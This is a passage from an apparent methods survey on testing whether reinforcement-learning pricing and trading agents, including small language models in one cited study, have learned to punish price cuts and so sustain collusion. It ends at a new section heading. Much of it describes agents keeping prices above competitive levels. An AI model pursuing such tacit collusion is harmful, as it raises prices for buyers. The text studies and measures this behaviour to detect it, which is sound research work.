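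The appendix repeats the test in many variants of the market. With three sellers instead of two, the profit gain falls to 64 percent and the punishment lasts about twelve periods, but 88 percent of forced cuts still don't pay. Two other variants gave quite different results:

| Market | Profit gain | Responder's price cut | Share of forced cuts that did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 13% | 94% |
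| Two-period memory | 57% | 3% | 44% |
| Third seller enters and leaves at random | 57–58% | under 1% | 43–45% |

In both of these variants, profits are well above the competitive level although more than half of the forced cuts would have been profitable, so reliable punishment of the forced cut is not what keeps prices high. With the longer memory, punishment is probably unreliable because the agents explored too little. Remembering two periods makes the table 225 times larger, but exploration declined at the same speed as before. Random exploration therefore updated a typical cell about 0.1 times instead of 20, and the agents had little chance to learn what to do after a departure.

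Longer memory weakens punishment, which is surprising because agents could ignore the extra period and use the same rules as before. This suggests that whether agents punish depends heavily on how thoroughly they have explored off-path situations, as well as on whether punishing would be worthwhile.

### Sellers that take turns

The sellers in this experiment set their prices simultaneously. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, considered this unlikely for competing software and made his sellers take turns. Klein's sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to produce, and buyers purchase 1 − p units from the cheaper seller at price p. Each seller chooses among seven prices between 0 and 1, and the monopoly price is 0.5. A seller bases its choice only on its rival's current price. This is enough to punish a price cut, because the rival's low price is still in effect when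 the seller's turn comes.

In 667 of Klein's 1,000 runs, neither seller could have earned more by changing its rule. Klein applied the forced deviation to the 241 of these runs in which the sellers also reached the highest possible joint profit. He credits the method to Calvano and colleagues, and notes that Xie and Chen had used a similar procedure in 2004, which they called a Nash test.

After the forced cut, the sellers undercut each other for a few periods before prices returned to the monopoly level. The deviator lost more during this price war than it had gained from the cut. But Klein had selected runs in which no alternative rule could earn the deviator more, so a forced cut could not have been profitable in any of them. The test shows what the punishment looks like, but it does not provide separate evidence that punishment deters, and the 241 runs cannot be used to estimate how often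 learning leads to deterrence.

In each of Klein's runs, prices return to the monopoly level in a single jump after the punishment. The jump comes at different times in different runs, so prices averaged over runs misleadingly seem to rise gradually.

When Klein let the sellers choose among 25 prices, almost no run ended with both sellers using their best rule. Prices cycled instead, with the sellers undercutting each other in small steps until one raised its price sharply. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark. A forced cut would be harder to interpret in these runs, because the responder would soon have lowered its price anyway. Only a comparison with the baseline run could separate its reaction from the ordinary cycle.

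Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, studied the range between simultaneous pricing and strict turn-taking by letting sellers update at random times and varying how often their updates coincided. To detect punishment, they compared trained agents' reactions to price cuts with those of untrained agents, which react arbitrarily. They found less collusion when updates coincided less often. The effect was small if agents could see the rival's current price, and much larger if they saw only the rival's average price since their own last update.

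### Demand that changes

When demand varies at random, the same forced price cut can lead to many paths of prices, rather than the single path it produces under constant demand, and whether the cut is profitable can depend on luck. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) adapted the test to this case. In each period, demand is either low or high with equal probability, and both sellers observe it before setting their prices. They sell identical goods at zero cost and choose among eleven prices from 0 to 5. The monopoly price is 3 when demand is low and 5 when it is high.

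At a discount factor of 0.96, the most common outcome, in 48 percent of runs, was both sellers charging the same price whatever the demand. This price averaged 2.64 and gave them 81 percent of the monopoly profit. Ye forced one seller to undercut by a single step of 0.5, simulated what followed 1,000 times, and calculated each time what that seller would have earned under the same demand without the cut. Prices took about 7.5 periods to return. Over those periods, the deviator earned 81 percent of what it would have earned without the cut if it had cut when demand was low, and 91 percent if it had cut when demand was high. The cut was profitable in 17 percent of low-demand cases and 31 percent of high-demand cases. Deterrence was therefore less reliable than in the 2020 experiment. Ye attributes this mainly to the identical goods, which let a seller capture the whole market by undercutting.

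The punishment also ended differently. In one of Ye's examples, both sellers charge 4 until one is forced to cut its price to 3.5. On one possible path, both then charge 1.5, then 1, then 4 again. Ye calls the last situation before prices jump back up like this a restart point. Different forced cuts in the same run mostly led to the same few restart points, and more than half of the returns went through the most common one.

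Ye contrasts these jumps with the gradual recovery in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 study and suggests two reasons for them. When demand varies, a rival's small price increase might be a response to high demand instead of a sign that the rival is returning to cooperation. A slow recovery would also tempt sellers to undercut whenever demand was high. But part of the contrast may come from how the results were averaged. Ye lined up the price paths by their final periods, so the jumps coincide. Calvano and colleagues lined theirs up by the forced price cut, so jumps at different times would average into a gradual rise, as they did in Klein's results.

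At a discount factor of 0.76, half of Ye's runs settled into a pattern that failed the deviation test. The sellers charged less when demand was high (1.06 on average) than when it was low (2.12), and still earned 40 percent of the monopoly profit. When demand was high, they often both charged 0.5, a price they would also use to punish. Because they remember only the last pair of prices, they cannot tell an ordinary low price from a punishment, so after a forced cut, play returns to its usual cycle before the deviator has lost much. Ye suspects that the pattern survives because the sellers spend most of their time in the cycle, which keeps reinforcing its prices, and their random experiments are spread over too many situations for them to learn that a cut would be profitable.

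## Choosing the deviation and measuring the response

To run a deviation test, an experimenter has to choose which price to force, how long to force it, whether the agents keep learning, and what counts as punishment. The same pair of agents can pass or fail depending on these choices, so it is best to make them before looking at any results.

### Running the test

The test starts once the agents have settled. The experimenter saves everything that affects what they do next, so that the run with the forced deviation and the baseline run start from the same point. For two Q-learners with frozen policies and constant demand, this means the last pair of prices and the two Q-tables. If the agents keep learning, the experimenter also saves their exploration rates. For agents that use a neural network instead of a table, the experimenter saves the network's weights and any stored experience the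 agents train on.

From this state the experimenter runs the market twice, once with the forced deviation and once without it. The deviator's memory has to contain the forced price, not the price its policy would have chosen, or its later behaviour will be wrong. For example, after a forced price cut, two win-stay-lose-shift sellers return to the high price in the second period if the deviator's memory contains the cut, but only in the third if it doesn't.

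If anything in the market is random, both runs should use the same random draws. The draws can easily differ by mistake, because skipping the deviator's choice may also skip a random number, which shifts every later draw. To avoid this, the experimenter can give the market and each agent separate streams of random numbers, and let the deviator's policy choose as usual before overriding its choice.

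The experimenter then repeats the test, making the other agent deviate. Sellers in the 2020 experiment often settled at different prices, and the one with the lower price usually has less to gain from a further cut, so a result for one seller may not hold for the other. If prices cycle, the experimenter should average the results from all points of the cycle and count the average as one observation, as Calvano and colleagues did, so that runs with long cycles don't get extra weight.

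Experimenters can also run the test during training. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports the deviator's gain from the same kind of forced price cut at several stages of learning. If the test is run on copies of the agents, the forced cuts don't affect the rest of the original agents' training.

### Defining the impulse response

Suppose the saved state is s, and the experimenter forces the deviator to charge x in period t. The responder's impulse response h periods later is

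IR(h) = E[p(t+h) | s, deviator forced to charge x in period t] − E[p(t+h) | s, nothing forced]

Here p is the responder's price and E is the average over any randomness. If the sellers price simultaneously, IR(0) is zero, because the responder cannot react until the next period. With frozen policies and constant demand, nothing is random, so one pair of runs gives IR exactly. For two win-stay-lose-shift sellers in the two-price market, IR(1) is 1.4729 − 1.9250 = −0.4521, and every later value is zero. For two tit-for-tat sellers, the response alternates between −0.4521 and zero forever.

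Carlson and Shephard (2026), in *When are time series predictions causal?*, define causal effects over time in the same way. They set an action at one moment, let later actions follow from the system's own rules, and compare the outcomes for two settings of that action. The rules and random influences must be the same in both cases. Because the rules may depend on the whole past, the definition also covers agents that keep learning.

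The term "impulse response" is familiar from macroeconomics, where researchers cannot rerun an economy with one thing changed. Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, estimated how six quarterly series, including the money supply, unemployment and wages, depended on one another's recent values in the United States and West Germany. He treated movements that past values did not predict as shocks, and traced how a typical shock to each series affected the others over time. But shocks to different series tended to occur together, so he had to decide which ones could affect the others immediately. He let money shocks affect all the other series immediately, and acknowledged that there was no unique best way to separate the shocks. A deviation test avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses the price change and knows that nothing else changed at the same time.

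Sims used a linear model, in which doubling a shock doubles the response, reversing the shock reverses the response, and the starting point makes no difference. Potter (1998), in *Nonlinear Impulse Response Functions*, shows that none of this has to hold in a nonlinear system. The response can also depend on random events after the shock, so he averages over them. Koop, Pesaran and Potter (1996), in *Impulse response analysis in nonlinear multivariate models*, extended this approach to several series at once. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *More Potent Monetary Policy?* (2007), summarises the calculation, which starts from a history that actually occurred, forecasts what follows with the shock, and subtracts the forecast made from the same history without specifying the shock.

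Learned pricing rules are usually far from linear. In the 2020 experiment, the responder cut its price by about the same amount after small and large deviations. An experimenter therefore cannot infer from one forced cut how the responder would react to a cut twice as large, a price rise, or the same cut from another point in a cycle.

Carlson and Shephard equate Sims's impulse response with an average effect, and that of Koop and colleagues with the effect given a particular history. *Econometric analysis of potential outcomes time series* (Rambachan and Shephard, 2019) had already given both impulse responses a causal interpretation. A deviation test measures the effect from one saved state. Averaging over many runs gives a useful summary, but reporting only the average loses the information about individual pairs.

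### Which price to force

The static best response is a natural choice for testing deterrence because it gives the deviator the largest possible gain in the period of the cut. Other experiments force the deviator to charge the one-shot Nash price. For a seller charging 1.78 in the 2020 market, the demand formula gives a one-period gain of about 0.011 from cutting to the Nash price, about a third of the 0.032 gain from the static best response. A weak punishment that deters the cut to the Nash price might therefore not deter the more profitable one.

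Testing price cuts of several sizes can show whether the responder tolerates small cuts and reacts only to large ones. The smallest cut on the grid is worth testing separately, particularly when goods are identical and a one-step cut can capture the whole market.

Den Boer and colleagues argue that experimenters should also test price increases. If one seller in the 2020 market raises its price from 1.78 to about the monopoly level, its own profit falls to about 0.26 and its rival's rises to about 0.40, so the rival has no loss to retaliate for. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the rival still cut its price after such an increase in 960 of their 1,024 pairs, to about 1.51 on average. Most of these rivals were therefore not reacting specifically to being undercut. They could still have been punishing the deviation, because collusive strategies may punish any departure from the agreed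 price.

A forced increase is also useful when sellers have settled at a low price. If two tit-for-tat sellers are stuck there and the experimenter raises one seller's price for a period, the other raises its price in the next period, whereas an always-defect seller would keep its price low. A price cut could not reveal this difference because both sellers already charge the lowest price.

Finally, the experimenter can force both sellers' prices at once. Calvano and colleagues followed the rules learned in one run from every starting pair of prices, and found that prices recovered from joint departures much as they did from a departure by one seller. The rules in that run therefore seem to react to a departure regardless of who made it.

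### How long to force it

After a one-period cut, the deviator's next choices influence how the responder behaves. Carlson and Shephard distinguish the total effect of an action, which includes the later actions it brings about, from the direct effect, which excludes them. Letting the deviator choose freely after the cut measures the total effect. To isolate the responder's reaction, the experimenter can instead hold the deviator at its baseline price after the cut.

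Den Boer and colleagues also recommend permanent price changes, which show whether the responder eventually stops punishing. The table gives the responder's prices in the two-price market, starting in the period after the first low price. In the column for a released deviator, both sellers use the same rule.

| Responder's rule | Deviator cuts once, then released | Deviator cuts once, then held high | Deviator held low |
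|---|---|---|---|
| Always high (CCCC) | high | high | high |
| Grim trigger (CDDD) | low for good | low for good | low for good |
| Tit-for-tat (CDCD) | low, high, low, high, … | low once, then high | low for good |
| Win-stay-lose-shift (CDDC) | low once, then high | low for good | low, high, low, high, … |

Two tit-for-tat sellers take turns undercutting each other because the deviator retaliates once it regains control of its price. If the experimenter holds the deviator at the high price, the responder returns to the high price after one period. A win-stay-lose-shift responder, by contrast, returns quickly to the high price only if the deviator prices low alongside it for a period. If the deviator goes straight back to the high price, the responder keeps undercutting it because doing so is profitable.

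The quick recovery in a standard test can therefore depend on both sellers, even when it looks like forgiveness by the responder. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* describes a similar recovery with more prices to choose from. After a punishment, sellers climb back through a series of matching prices, each slightly higher than the last, and this works only if both raise their prices together. This is a good reason to record both agents' prices and to run at least one test in which the deviator doesn't return to its own policy.

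### Learning on or off

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switch learning off for every test. They argue that firms would train their software in advance and then use the frozen policy in the market. If firms instead let their agents keep learning, a test with learning on is closer to practice, but its results reflect both the existing policy and whatever the agents learn from the forced price cut.

For Q-learners that remember the last pair of prices, the first reaction is the same whether or not the responder keeps learning during the test. After the other agent cuts its price, a responder that is still learning updates its estimate for charging its old price after the settled pair of prices. It then chooses its next price using its estimates for the new pair, which that update has not changed. Learning can affect the response only in later periods, for example if play returns to the settled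 pair and the responder's old price now looks less profitable.

Running both versions from the same saved state helps separate these effects. A reaction that appears with learning off comes from the existing policy. If prices fall only with learning on, the agents have learned something new, perhaps that undercutting is profitable. The comparison matters more when the forced deviation is longer, because the agents have more time to learn.

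### How long to watch

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso record prices from five periods before the forced deviation to forty periods after it. Prices in the two runs should be identical before the deviation, and any earlier difference indicates a mistake in the set-up. Forty periods is more than long enough for the 2020 market. Calvano and colleagues traced one run from every pair of prices, and prices took at most 18 periods to return.

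If policies are frozen and demand is constant, the experimenter can stop as soon as a situation recurs, because play repeats from then on. The 2020 market has only 225 situations, so this must happen within 225 periods. If demand is random or the set of situations is much larger, the experimenter needs a fixed window and should check that a longer one gives the same answer.

Price cycles can make a complete recovery look like a permanent response. Suppose the responder's price alternates between 1.70 and 1.80, and a forced cut delays this cycle by one period. After the recovery, the responder charges 1.70 when the baseline price is 1.80 and vice versa, so the impulse response alternates between −0.10 and 0.10 forever, even though the sellers are back in their old cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore count prices as having returned if they re-enter the same cycle.

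### Counting punishments

An average price path may not match any of the runs behind it. If half the responders cut their price by 0.24 and the rest do nothing, the average cut is 0.12, just as if every responder had cut by 0.12. Den Boer and colleagues make this objection to the averages in the 2020 experiment. Calvano and colleagues also showed the range and middle half of the price changes in each period, but den Boer and colleagues reply that individual prices could still have zigzagged, with a run near the bottom of the range in one period and near the top in the next.

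Lopes de Moraes and De Losso improve on this by plotting the share of runs at each price in each period, which shows when responders fall into separate groups. The plot still does not track individual runs, so den Boer and colleagues propose formally defining a reward-and-punishment scheme and counting the runs that meet the definition.

They could do this exactly in their two-price market by reading the learned rules. By the end of 1,000 simulations, both sellers were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time, but only about 43 percent of the runs ended with both sellers on grim trigger or both on win-stay-lose-shift, the two pairs that met their definition. So much of the high pricing came from other rules. Their definition is demanding. Also, with fifteen prices there are far too many pairs of rules to check one by one.

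Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar (2025), in *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a much weaker rule. They studied two neural-network sellers in a market where costs could rise with inflation. They forced one seller to charge the Nash price at step 350,000 of a 400,000-step run. They counted the case as supporting cooperation if the other seller lowered its price within the next five steps, and as negative if it made no adjustment. A seller that only raised its price would fit neither category.

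Only two of the 50 runs met this rule, and in the other 48 the responder's price did not move. Because the rule is so easy to satisfy, this is fairly strong evidence that most of these sellers had not learned to punish that deviation. With so few runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share meeting the rule is wide, from about 0.5 to 14 percent.

If most runs had met the rule, the result would have been much less informative. The rule doesn't require a comparison with a baseline run, so a price that was about to fall anyway would count. It also doesn't require the cut to be unprofitable or prices to recover.

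Even a responder that has learned almost nothing could pass. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the 2020 agents' starting estimates make 1.58 the best price. Two sellers could learn to charge 1.78 after both charged 1.78, but still have their starting estimates for every other situation. Any forced deviation would then send both to 1.58, where they would stay. The weak rule would count this as punishment, and the deviation would be unprofitable, since each seller would earn about 0.27 per period instead of 0.32. Requiring prices to return would exclude this pair. The 2020 agents explored too much to keep so many of their starting estimates, but agents with larger tables or less training may not have.

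A stricter rule that requires prices to return excludes grim trigger, which can also deter a price cut. It is therefore better to report each requirement separately before combining them. The counts from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso show how much the definition matters. Each row below adds a requirement to the one above. The table uses ranges because the paper's totals for each requirement do not show exactly how many pairs met several at once.

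| Requirement | Pairs meeting it, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| Responder cuts its price after the forced cut | 1,013 |
| Prices also return, and the forced cut does not pay | 917 to 946 |
| Responder also does not cut after a forced price rise | 64 at most |

The last requirement is too strict as a general definition of punishment, because a strategy can punish deviations in either direction. But without the underlying test, an experimenter could easily describe all these responders as retaliating against undercutting.

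The share also depends on which runs the experimenter includes. In runs that settle at competitive prices, the agents have no high price to defend, so it makes sense to report one share for all runs and another for runs with supracompetitive prices.

### A protocol

The following procedure covers the main choices in testing a pair of pricing agents. Experimenters can adapt it to other games by replacing prices with the relevant actions.

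1. **Write down the rules first.** Specify the forced prices, the observation window, the runs to include and the definition of punishment.
2. **Train the agents until they settle.** Keep a record of every run, including those that never settle or end at low prices.
3. **Save the complete state.** Use copies for all tests, and check that two copies with nothing forced produce identical runs.
4. **Turn off learning and exploration.** If the agents will keep learning in use, repeat the tests with learning on.
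5. **Run the baseline.** Follow prices and profits until play repeats. If it may not repeat, use at least forty periods and check a longer window.
6. **Force the main deviation.** Make one agent charge its static best response for one period, store that price in its memory, and release it. Record both agents' prices and profits for as long as in the baseline.
7. **Cover the other starting points.** Repeat from every point of a price cycle and average the results into one observation. Then make the other agent the deviator. If the market is random, repeat with many sets of draws, using the same set for each forced run and its baseline.
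8. **Vary the deviation.** Try the smallest possible cut, the one-shot Nash price and a price increase. Also try a one-period cut after which the deviator stays at its baseline price, and a cut that lasts for the whole window.
9. **Test untrained agents.** Apply the same forced deviations to see how often arbitrary or starting policies produce a similar response.
10. **Score every run.** Record whether the responder's price falls below the baseline at its first opportunity, whether the deviator loses at least as much as it gained, and whether both prices return to their old level or cycle. Give the count for each condition and for all three together, with each agent as the deviator.
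11. **Show the individual results.** Plot the share of runs at each price in every period alongside the average, and include examples of runs that failed.

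## Working out whether the deviation pays

A seller that cuts its price may still profit even if its rival cuts its price in response, because the rival's cut may be too small or too brief to cancel the gain. To find out whether the response deters price cuts, the experimenter has to add up the deviator's profits.

### Three runs

The calculation uses three totals. Each is the deviator's discounted profit from the period of the forced deviation onwards:

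- V(baseline), with nothing forced
- V(held), with the forced deviation, while the experimenter holds the responder to the prices it charged in the baseline run
- V(free), with the forced deviation, while the responder follows its own policy

The gain from an unanswered deviation is G = V(held) − V(baseline). The loss from the responder's reaction is H = V(held) − V(free). The deviation brings no profit if V(free) ≤ V(baseline), and subtracting both sides from V(held) gives H ≥ G. This is the deterrence condition, which requires the deviator's loss from the reaction to be at least as large as the gain from an unanswered deviation.

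V(held) cancels out of the comparison, so two runs are enough to show whether the deviation was profitable, but the experimenter needs the held run to find out why. In the 2020 market, for example, a seller forced to raise its price from 1.78 to about the monopoly price loses money even if its rival does not react. Two runs would show that this deviation was unprofitable, but not that G is negative, which means the seller had no incentive to deviate in the first place. A test of deterrence should therefore require G to be positive as well as H ≥ G.

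### The two-price market

Two win-stay-lose-shift sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 each earn 0.3375 per period at the high price. A forced price cut earns the deviator 0.3679, a gain of 0.0304. In the next period both price low and the deviator earns 0.2229, a loss of 0.1146, or 0.1089 after discounting by one period. Both then return to the high price, so the cut costs the deviator 0.0785 overall.

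The cut brings no profit if δ(R − P) ≥ T − R, where δ is the discount factor, so δ must be at least 0.0304 / 0.1146 = 0.2653. A seller with a lower discount factor would gain from the cut even though its rival punishes it.

Against grim trigger, the deviator loses 0.1146 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.95, those periods together carry 19 times the weight of the present one, so H is about 2.18. The condition becomes δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R, and the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.2097. This is only slightly lower than the threshold for win-stay-lose-shift, even though grim trigger's punishment costs the deviator twenty times as much at 0.95, because an impatient seller gives little weight to profits after the next period.

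| Rule of both sellers | G | H | Overall change for the deviator | Discount factor needed to deter the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.0304 | 0.1089 | −0.0785 | 0.2653 |
| Grim trigger | 0.0304 | 2.1774 | −2.1470 | 0.2097 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.0304 | 1.8573 | −1.8269 | 0.1385 |
| Always high | 0.0304 | 0 | +0.0304 | none is enough |

If the rival never reacts, H is zero and the cut pays at every discount factor.

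In the table's held runs, the deviator returns to the high price after its forced cut. If it follows win-stay-lose-shift instead, it keeps undercutting, because that rule repeats whatever has just paid well and the rival never responds. G then rises to 0.608 and H to 0.686. The difference between them is still 0.0785, so the verdict doesn't change, but G and H are comparable across studies only if the studies treat the deviator the same way. An advantage of letting the deviator follow its own policy is that any costly mistakes it makes after the forced period affect both runs with a deviation, so they lower G instead of making the responder's punishment look harsher.

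Tit-for-tat deters the cut at the lowest discount factor in the table, but a patient seller using tit-for-tat would rather let a cut pass than retaliate. The deterrence condition for a single cut measures how severe the punishment is, but doesn't establish that the responder has an interest in carrying it out.

To show that the strategies form a perfect equilibrium, the experimenter would have to test many more deviations. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, restate Abreu's result for strategies with one fixed punishment per player. Such strategies form a perfect equilibrium exactly when the gain from deviating is no larger than the loss from punishment for every player, in every period of the agreed path and of every punishment. Testing deviations that last one period is enough, provided they are tested after every possible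 history. With two sellers, fifteen prices and a one-period memory, there are 225 possible situations, and each seller has 14 alternative prices in each. That makes 6,300 deviations, whereas the standard test usually tries one for each seller.

In the two-price market, the shortcut happens to work for two of the rules. When nobody explores, the equilibrium conditions that den Boer and colleagues derive for win-stay-lose-shift and grim trigger reduce to the thresholds in the table. But they also construct a pair of rules that would pass the test with one seller as the deviator and fail it with the other. One seller follows CCDC and the other CDCC. If the experimenter forces the CCDC seller to cut, both price low in the next period and then return to the high price, as two win-stay-lose-shift sellers would. If the CDCC seller cuts, its rival keeps the high price, and the deviator returns to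 it one period later, having gained an extra 0.0304.

### Gains and losses in trained agents

In the 2020 market, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the forced cut earned the deviator an extra 0.035 on average in the period of the cut and then cost it 0.208 in discounted profit, about six times the gain. The cut still paid in 78 of their 1,024 pairs, where the responder reacted too mildly. Most of these agents could also have gained from a deviation planned over many periods.

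Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found two cases in which the other agent did not react to a deviation at all. In the first, Q-learning agents trading an asset had learned to raise their joint profit by keeping their orders small. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more aggressively, it gained 23 percent of one period's Nash profit. In the second, a pricing market, they paired two copies of a small language model that they had trained against a tit-for-tat seller. The model had learned to avoid punishment but had not learned to punish. Both copies charged slightly more than the monopoly price, but neither responded when the other cut its price by 10 percent, and the deviator gained 39 percent of one period's Nash profit.

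Whether a deviation pays can also depend on the size of the price cut. Tran and Yu trained other copies against a seller that often undercut them, and these copies learned to match price cuts. On average, cuts of up to 5 percent still paid, while cuts of 20 percent did not. The copies had settled above the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, so a small matched cut brought them closer to it and a large one took them well below it.

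A positive H does not require a punishment strategy either. A rival that only maximises its current profit also lowers its price after a cut, and in this pricing market it does so by 29 to 44 percent of the cut. Tran and Yu found that when prices are near the cartel level, the deviator's profit does little to distinguish such a rival from a punisher, so they also compare the size of the price response with that of a profit-maximising rival.

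The length of the observation window also affects H. Tran and Yu count profits in the period of the deviation and the next four to eight periods. That covers a brief punishment, but at a discount factor of 0.95, eight periods include only about a third of the loss from grim trigger. If prices haven't recovered by the end of the window, the experimenter should add the value of the remaining loss.

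### Two traders selling the same asset

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) applied the three-run comparison to optimal execution, the problem of selling a large holding before a deadline without driving the price down too far. Two agents each have 100 units of the same asset to sell within ten periods, starting from a price of 10. Each unit that either agent sells lowers the price both receive in that period by 0.002 and all later prices by 0.001. An agent's cost is 1,000, the value of its holding at the starting price, minus the cash it receives.

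If both agents follow the same schedule, each pays 10 plus 0.003 times the sum of its squared sales. This cost is lowest, at 13 each, when they sell 10 units in every period. But each agent can gain by selling before the other's sales have lowered the price. Starting from even selling, an agent that moves one unit from the last period to the first saves about 0.087 and raises the other agent's cost by 0.09.

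Competition therefore leads both to sell too early. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives a formula for the Nash schedule when agents fix their sales in advance. With these price effects, each agent sells about 19 units in the first period and 4 in the last, at a cost of about 13.7. So cooperation saves each agent only about 5 percent. The later experiment uses a slightly different Nash benchmark, in which the agents can adjust to each other along the way.

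The researchers trained ten pairs of agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a neural network in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. Each agent sees the price, its remaining holding, the time, and the past prices and its own past sales from the current ten-period episode. It never sees the other agent's sales but can infer them from the price. After 40,000 episodes of training, both agents in all ten pairs had lower costs than at the Nash benchmark, but higher costs than with even selling.

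The earlier paper provides a control for this result. Agents that had to choose their whole schedule in advance, and so could not react to anything, ended up at the Nash benchmark when the price effects worked as they do here. Agents that saw only the current price stayed close to the benchmark. Costs below the benchmark became frequent and persistent only when the agents could see the history of the episode. One would expect this if the agents cooperate because they can react to each other, but it doesn't show that the reactions are punishments.

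### Finding a profitable deviation and imposing it

In the pricing market, the demand formula gives the most profitable one-period cut directly. Here the researchers used training to find a profitable deviation. They averaged the sales of all twenty agents into one schedule and had a fixed trader follow it regardless of what happened. They then trained ten new agents against this trader, and all ten learned to sell at a lower cost than if they had followed the schedule themselves.

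Koulouris and Campajola averaged the new agents' sales and used the first sale in that average as the forced deviation. They then returned to the original pairs, turned learning off, and made one agent start with this sale before following its own policy from the second period. The other agent sold more than usual in periods 2 to 5 and less later. Selling early lowers the price while the deviator still has most of its holding.

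Lower costs are better for the agents, so the signs in the definitions reverse. If C is the deviator's cost over the whole episode, then G = C(baseline) − C(held) and H = C(free) − C(held). In the held run, the responder repeats the sales it would have made without the deviation. The researchers tested each pair in 500 episodes with each agent as the deviator, for a total of 10,000 cases. In every case, G was positive and H was larger than G.

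The figure of 10,000 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 500 episodes for a pair are nearly identical, because prices have almost no random movement and the agents' choices have none. Only the ten pairs are independent, and ten successes out of ten give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 69 to 100 percent for the share of such pairs that would pass. The result is still consistent across both roles and all ten training runs.

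The reactions are also small. On average, the responder changes its sales in any one period by around a tenth of a unit or less, out of a holding of 100. This is enough to make the deviation unprofitable because the deviator gains little from the forced sale when it then goes back to its old policy.

### What punishing costs the responder

After the same deviation, the responder's own average cost was almost the same whether it punished or kept to its old schedule. Koulouris and Campajola contrast this with experiments in which people pay to punish others, and with theories of price wars in which every firm loses profit.

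The researchers also sampled thousands of schedules close to the responder's actual one. Some would have lowered the responder's cost while doing less harm to the deviator. They interpret this as evidence of punishment, since the responder punished more than its immediate interest required.

But the same finding makes it less clear that the threat is credible, because a responder that could do better with a milder response has no obvious reason to carry it out. An imperfectly trained network will also often miss a slightly better schedule close to its own, whether or not it is punishing anyone. It would help to sample schedules in the same way when nobody has deviated. If the agents miss equally large savings in that case, the missed savings after a deviation are probably due to ordinary learning error.

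The deadline is another reason to doubt that the threats are credible. When a game has a known last period, players can reason backwards from the end and discard any threat they would not want to carry out. This reasoning normally leads to the Nash benchmark for agents that can adjust along the way, but the trained agents have lower costs than that benchmark. Their punishments may therefore be learned habits that happen to make the tested deviation unprofitable.

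Koulouris and Campajola also looked for the same deviation, unforced, during training. First sales within 0.01 units of the forced one became more common until about episode 18,000 and then rarer, as did cases in which the other agent responded by selling more. They suggest that the agents learned to avoid the deviation because it brought punishment. The agents' usual first sale may instead have passed through this narrow range as their policies changed, while they were also exploring less. The cases with extra selling are a subset of the sales in this range, so they could rise and fall for the same reason.

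### How much the responder has to change

If a responder behaves almost the same way after a deviation as before, it can't reduce the deviator's payoff much. Sivachandran and Paleja turn this into a minimum change in behaviour for repeated games, and use it in a training method that discourages punishment. They measure the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each action after cooperation and after a deviation. It is 0 if the responder behaves identically in both cases and 1 if the two cases have no actions in common. For the frozen rules in the two-price market, the distance can only be 0 or 1, so a minimum adds little. A minimum is more informative when behaviour can change by degrees.

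Koulouris and Campajola derive a version for their trading market. They measure the share of its holding that the responder sells at a different time because of the deviation. If its sale in period s changes by z(s), that share is the sum of |z(s)| divided by twice the holding. The changes add up to zero because the responder has to sell everything with or without the deviation.

How much each of those sales costs the deviator depends on the period in which it occurs. Suppose the deviator sells 10 units in every period. A unit that the responder sells in period 2 lowers the price of the deviator's 10 units in that period by 0.002 each and the price of its 80 later units by 0.001 each, which costs the deviator 0.10 in total. A unit sold in the last period costs the deviator only 0.02. Moving one unit from the last period to period 2 raises the deviator's cost by 0.08, and moving a unit between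 any other two periods after the first raises it by no more than that.

Write Ω for this largest difference, Q for the responder's holding, and A for the change in the deviator's cost that comes from its own adjustment to the faster selling. The reaction can then meet the deterrence condition only if

share of the holding moved ≥ (G − A) / (QΩ)

For example, if G − A were 0.04, the responder would have to move at least 0.04 / (100 × 0.08) = 0.5 percent of its holding, or half a unit. The researchers let the deviator's actual sales vary from case to case and average over the cases.

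The measured change was above the minimum in every run. This adds no independent evidence of deterrence, because the inequality follows algebraically from the deterrence condition, H ≥ G. The minimum is more useful for ruling deterrence out, because if the responder moves less than this share, its reaction can't have cancelled the gain.

### One deviation and almost no noise

The experiment tests only one size of first sale, so it can't reveal whether deviating in a later period pays. Later deviations leave less time for punishment, and some leave none. Suppose both agents sell 10 units every period, except that one sells 11 in period 9 and 9 in the last period. This saves it 0.007, and the other agent can't respond, because in the last period it has to sell whatever it has left. The trained agents don't sell exactly evenly, so this deviation might not pay against them.

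Punishment also depends on the other agent noticing the deviation. Selling one extra unit lowers the next price by only 0.001. Koulouris and Campajola set the random price movement to about a billionth per period, so even a tiny deviation is visible. They took this setting from Lillo and Macrì (2024), who also tried noise levels of 0.001 and 0.01 in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*. At 0.001, a typical random movement in Koulouris and Campajola's market would be as large as the effect of one extra unit, and at 0.01 it would be ten times as large.

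Lillo and Macrì used a different learning algorithm and a market in which an agent's sales lower the other's price only from the next period. With almost no noise, both agents had lower costs than at the Nash benchmark in most runs. At the two higher noise levels, this happened in only about half of the runs, and in many of the remaining runs one agent gained at the other's expense. They did not force deviations, so their results don't show whether noise had weakened any punishment. Repeating the three-run test at these noise levels would show whether the responder still punishes a deviation it can barely distinguish from noise.

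## Where the test misleads

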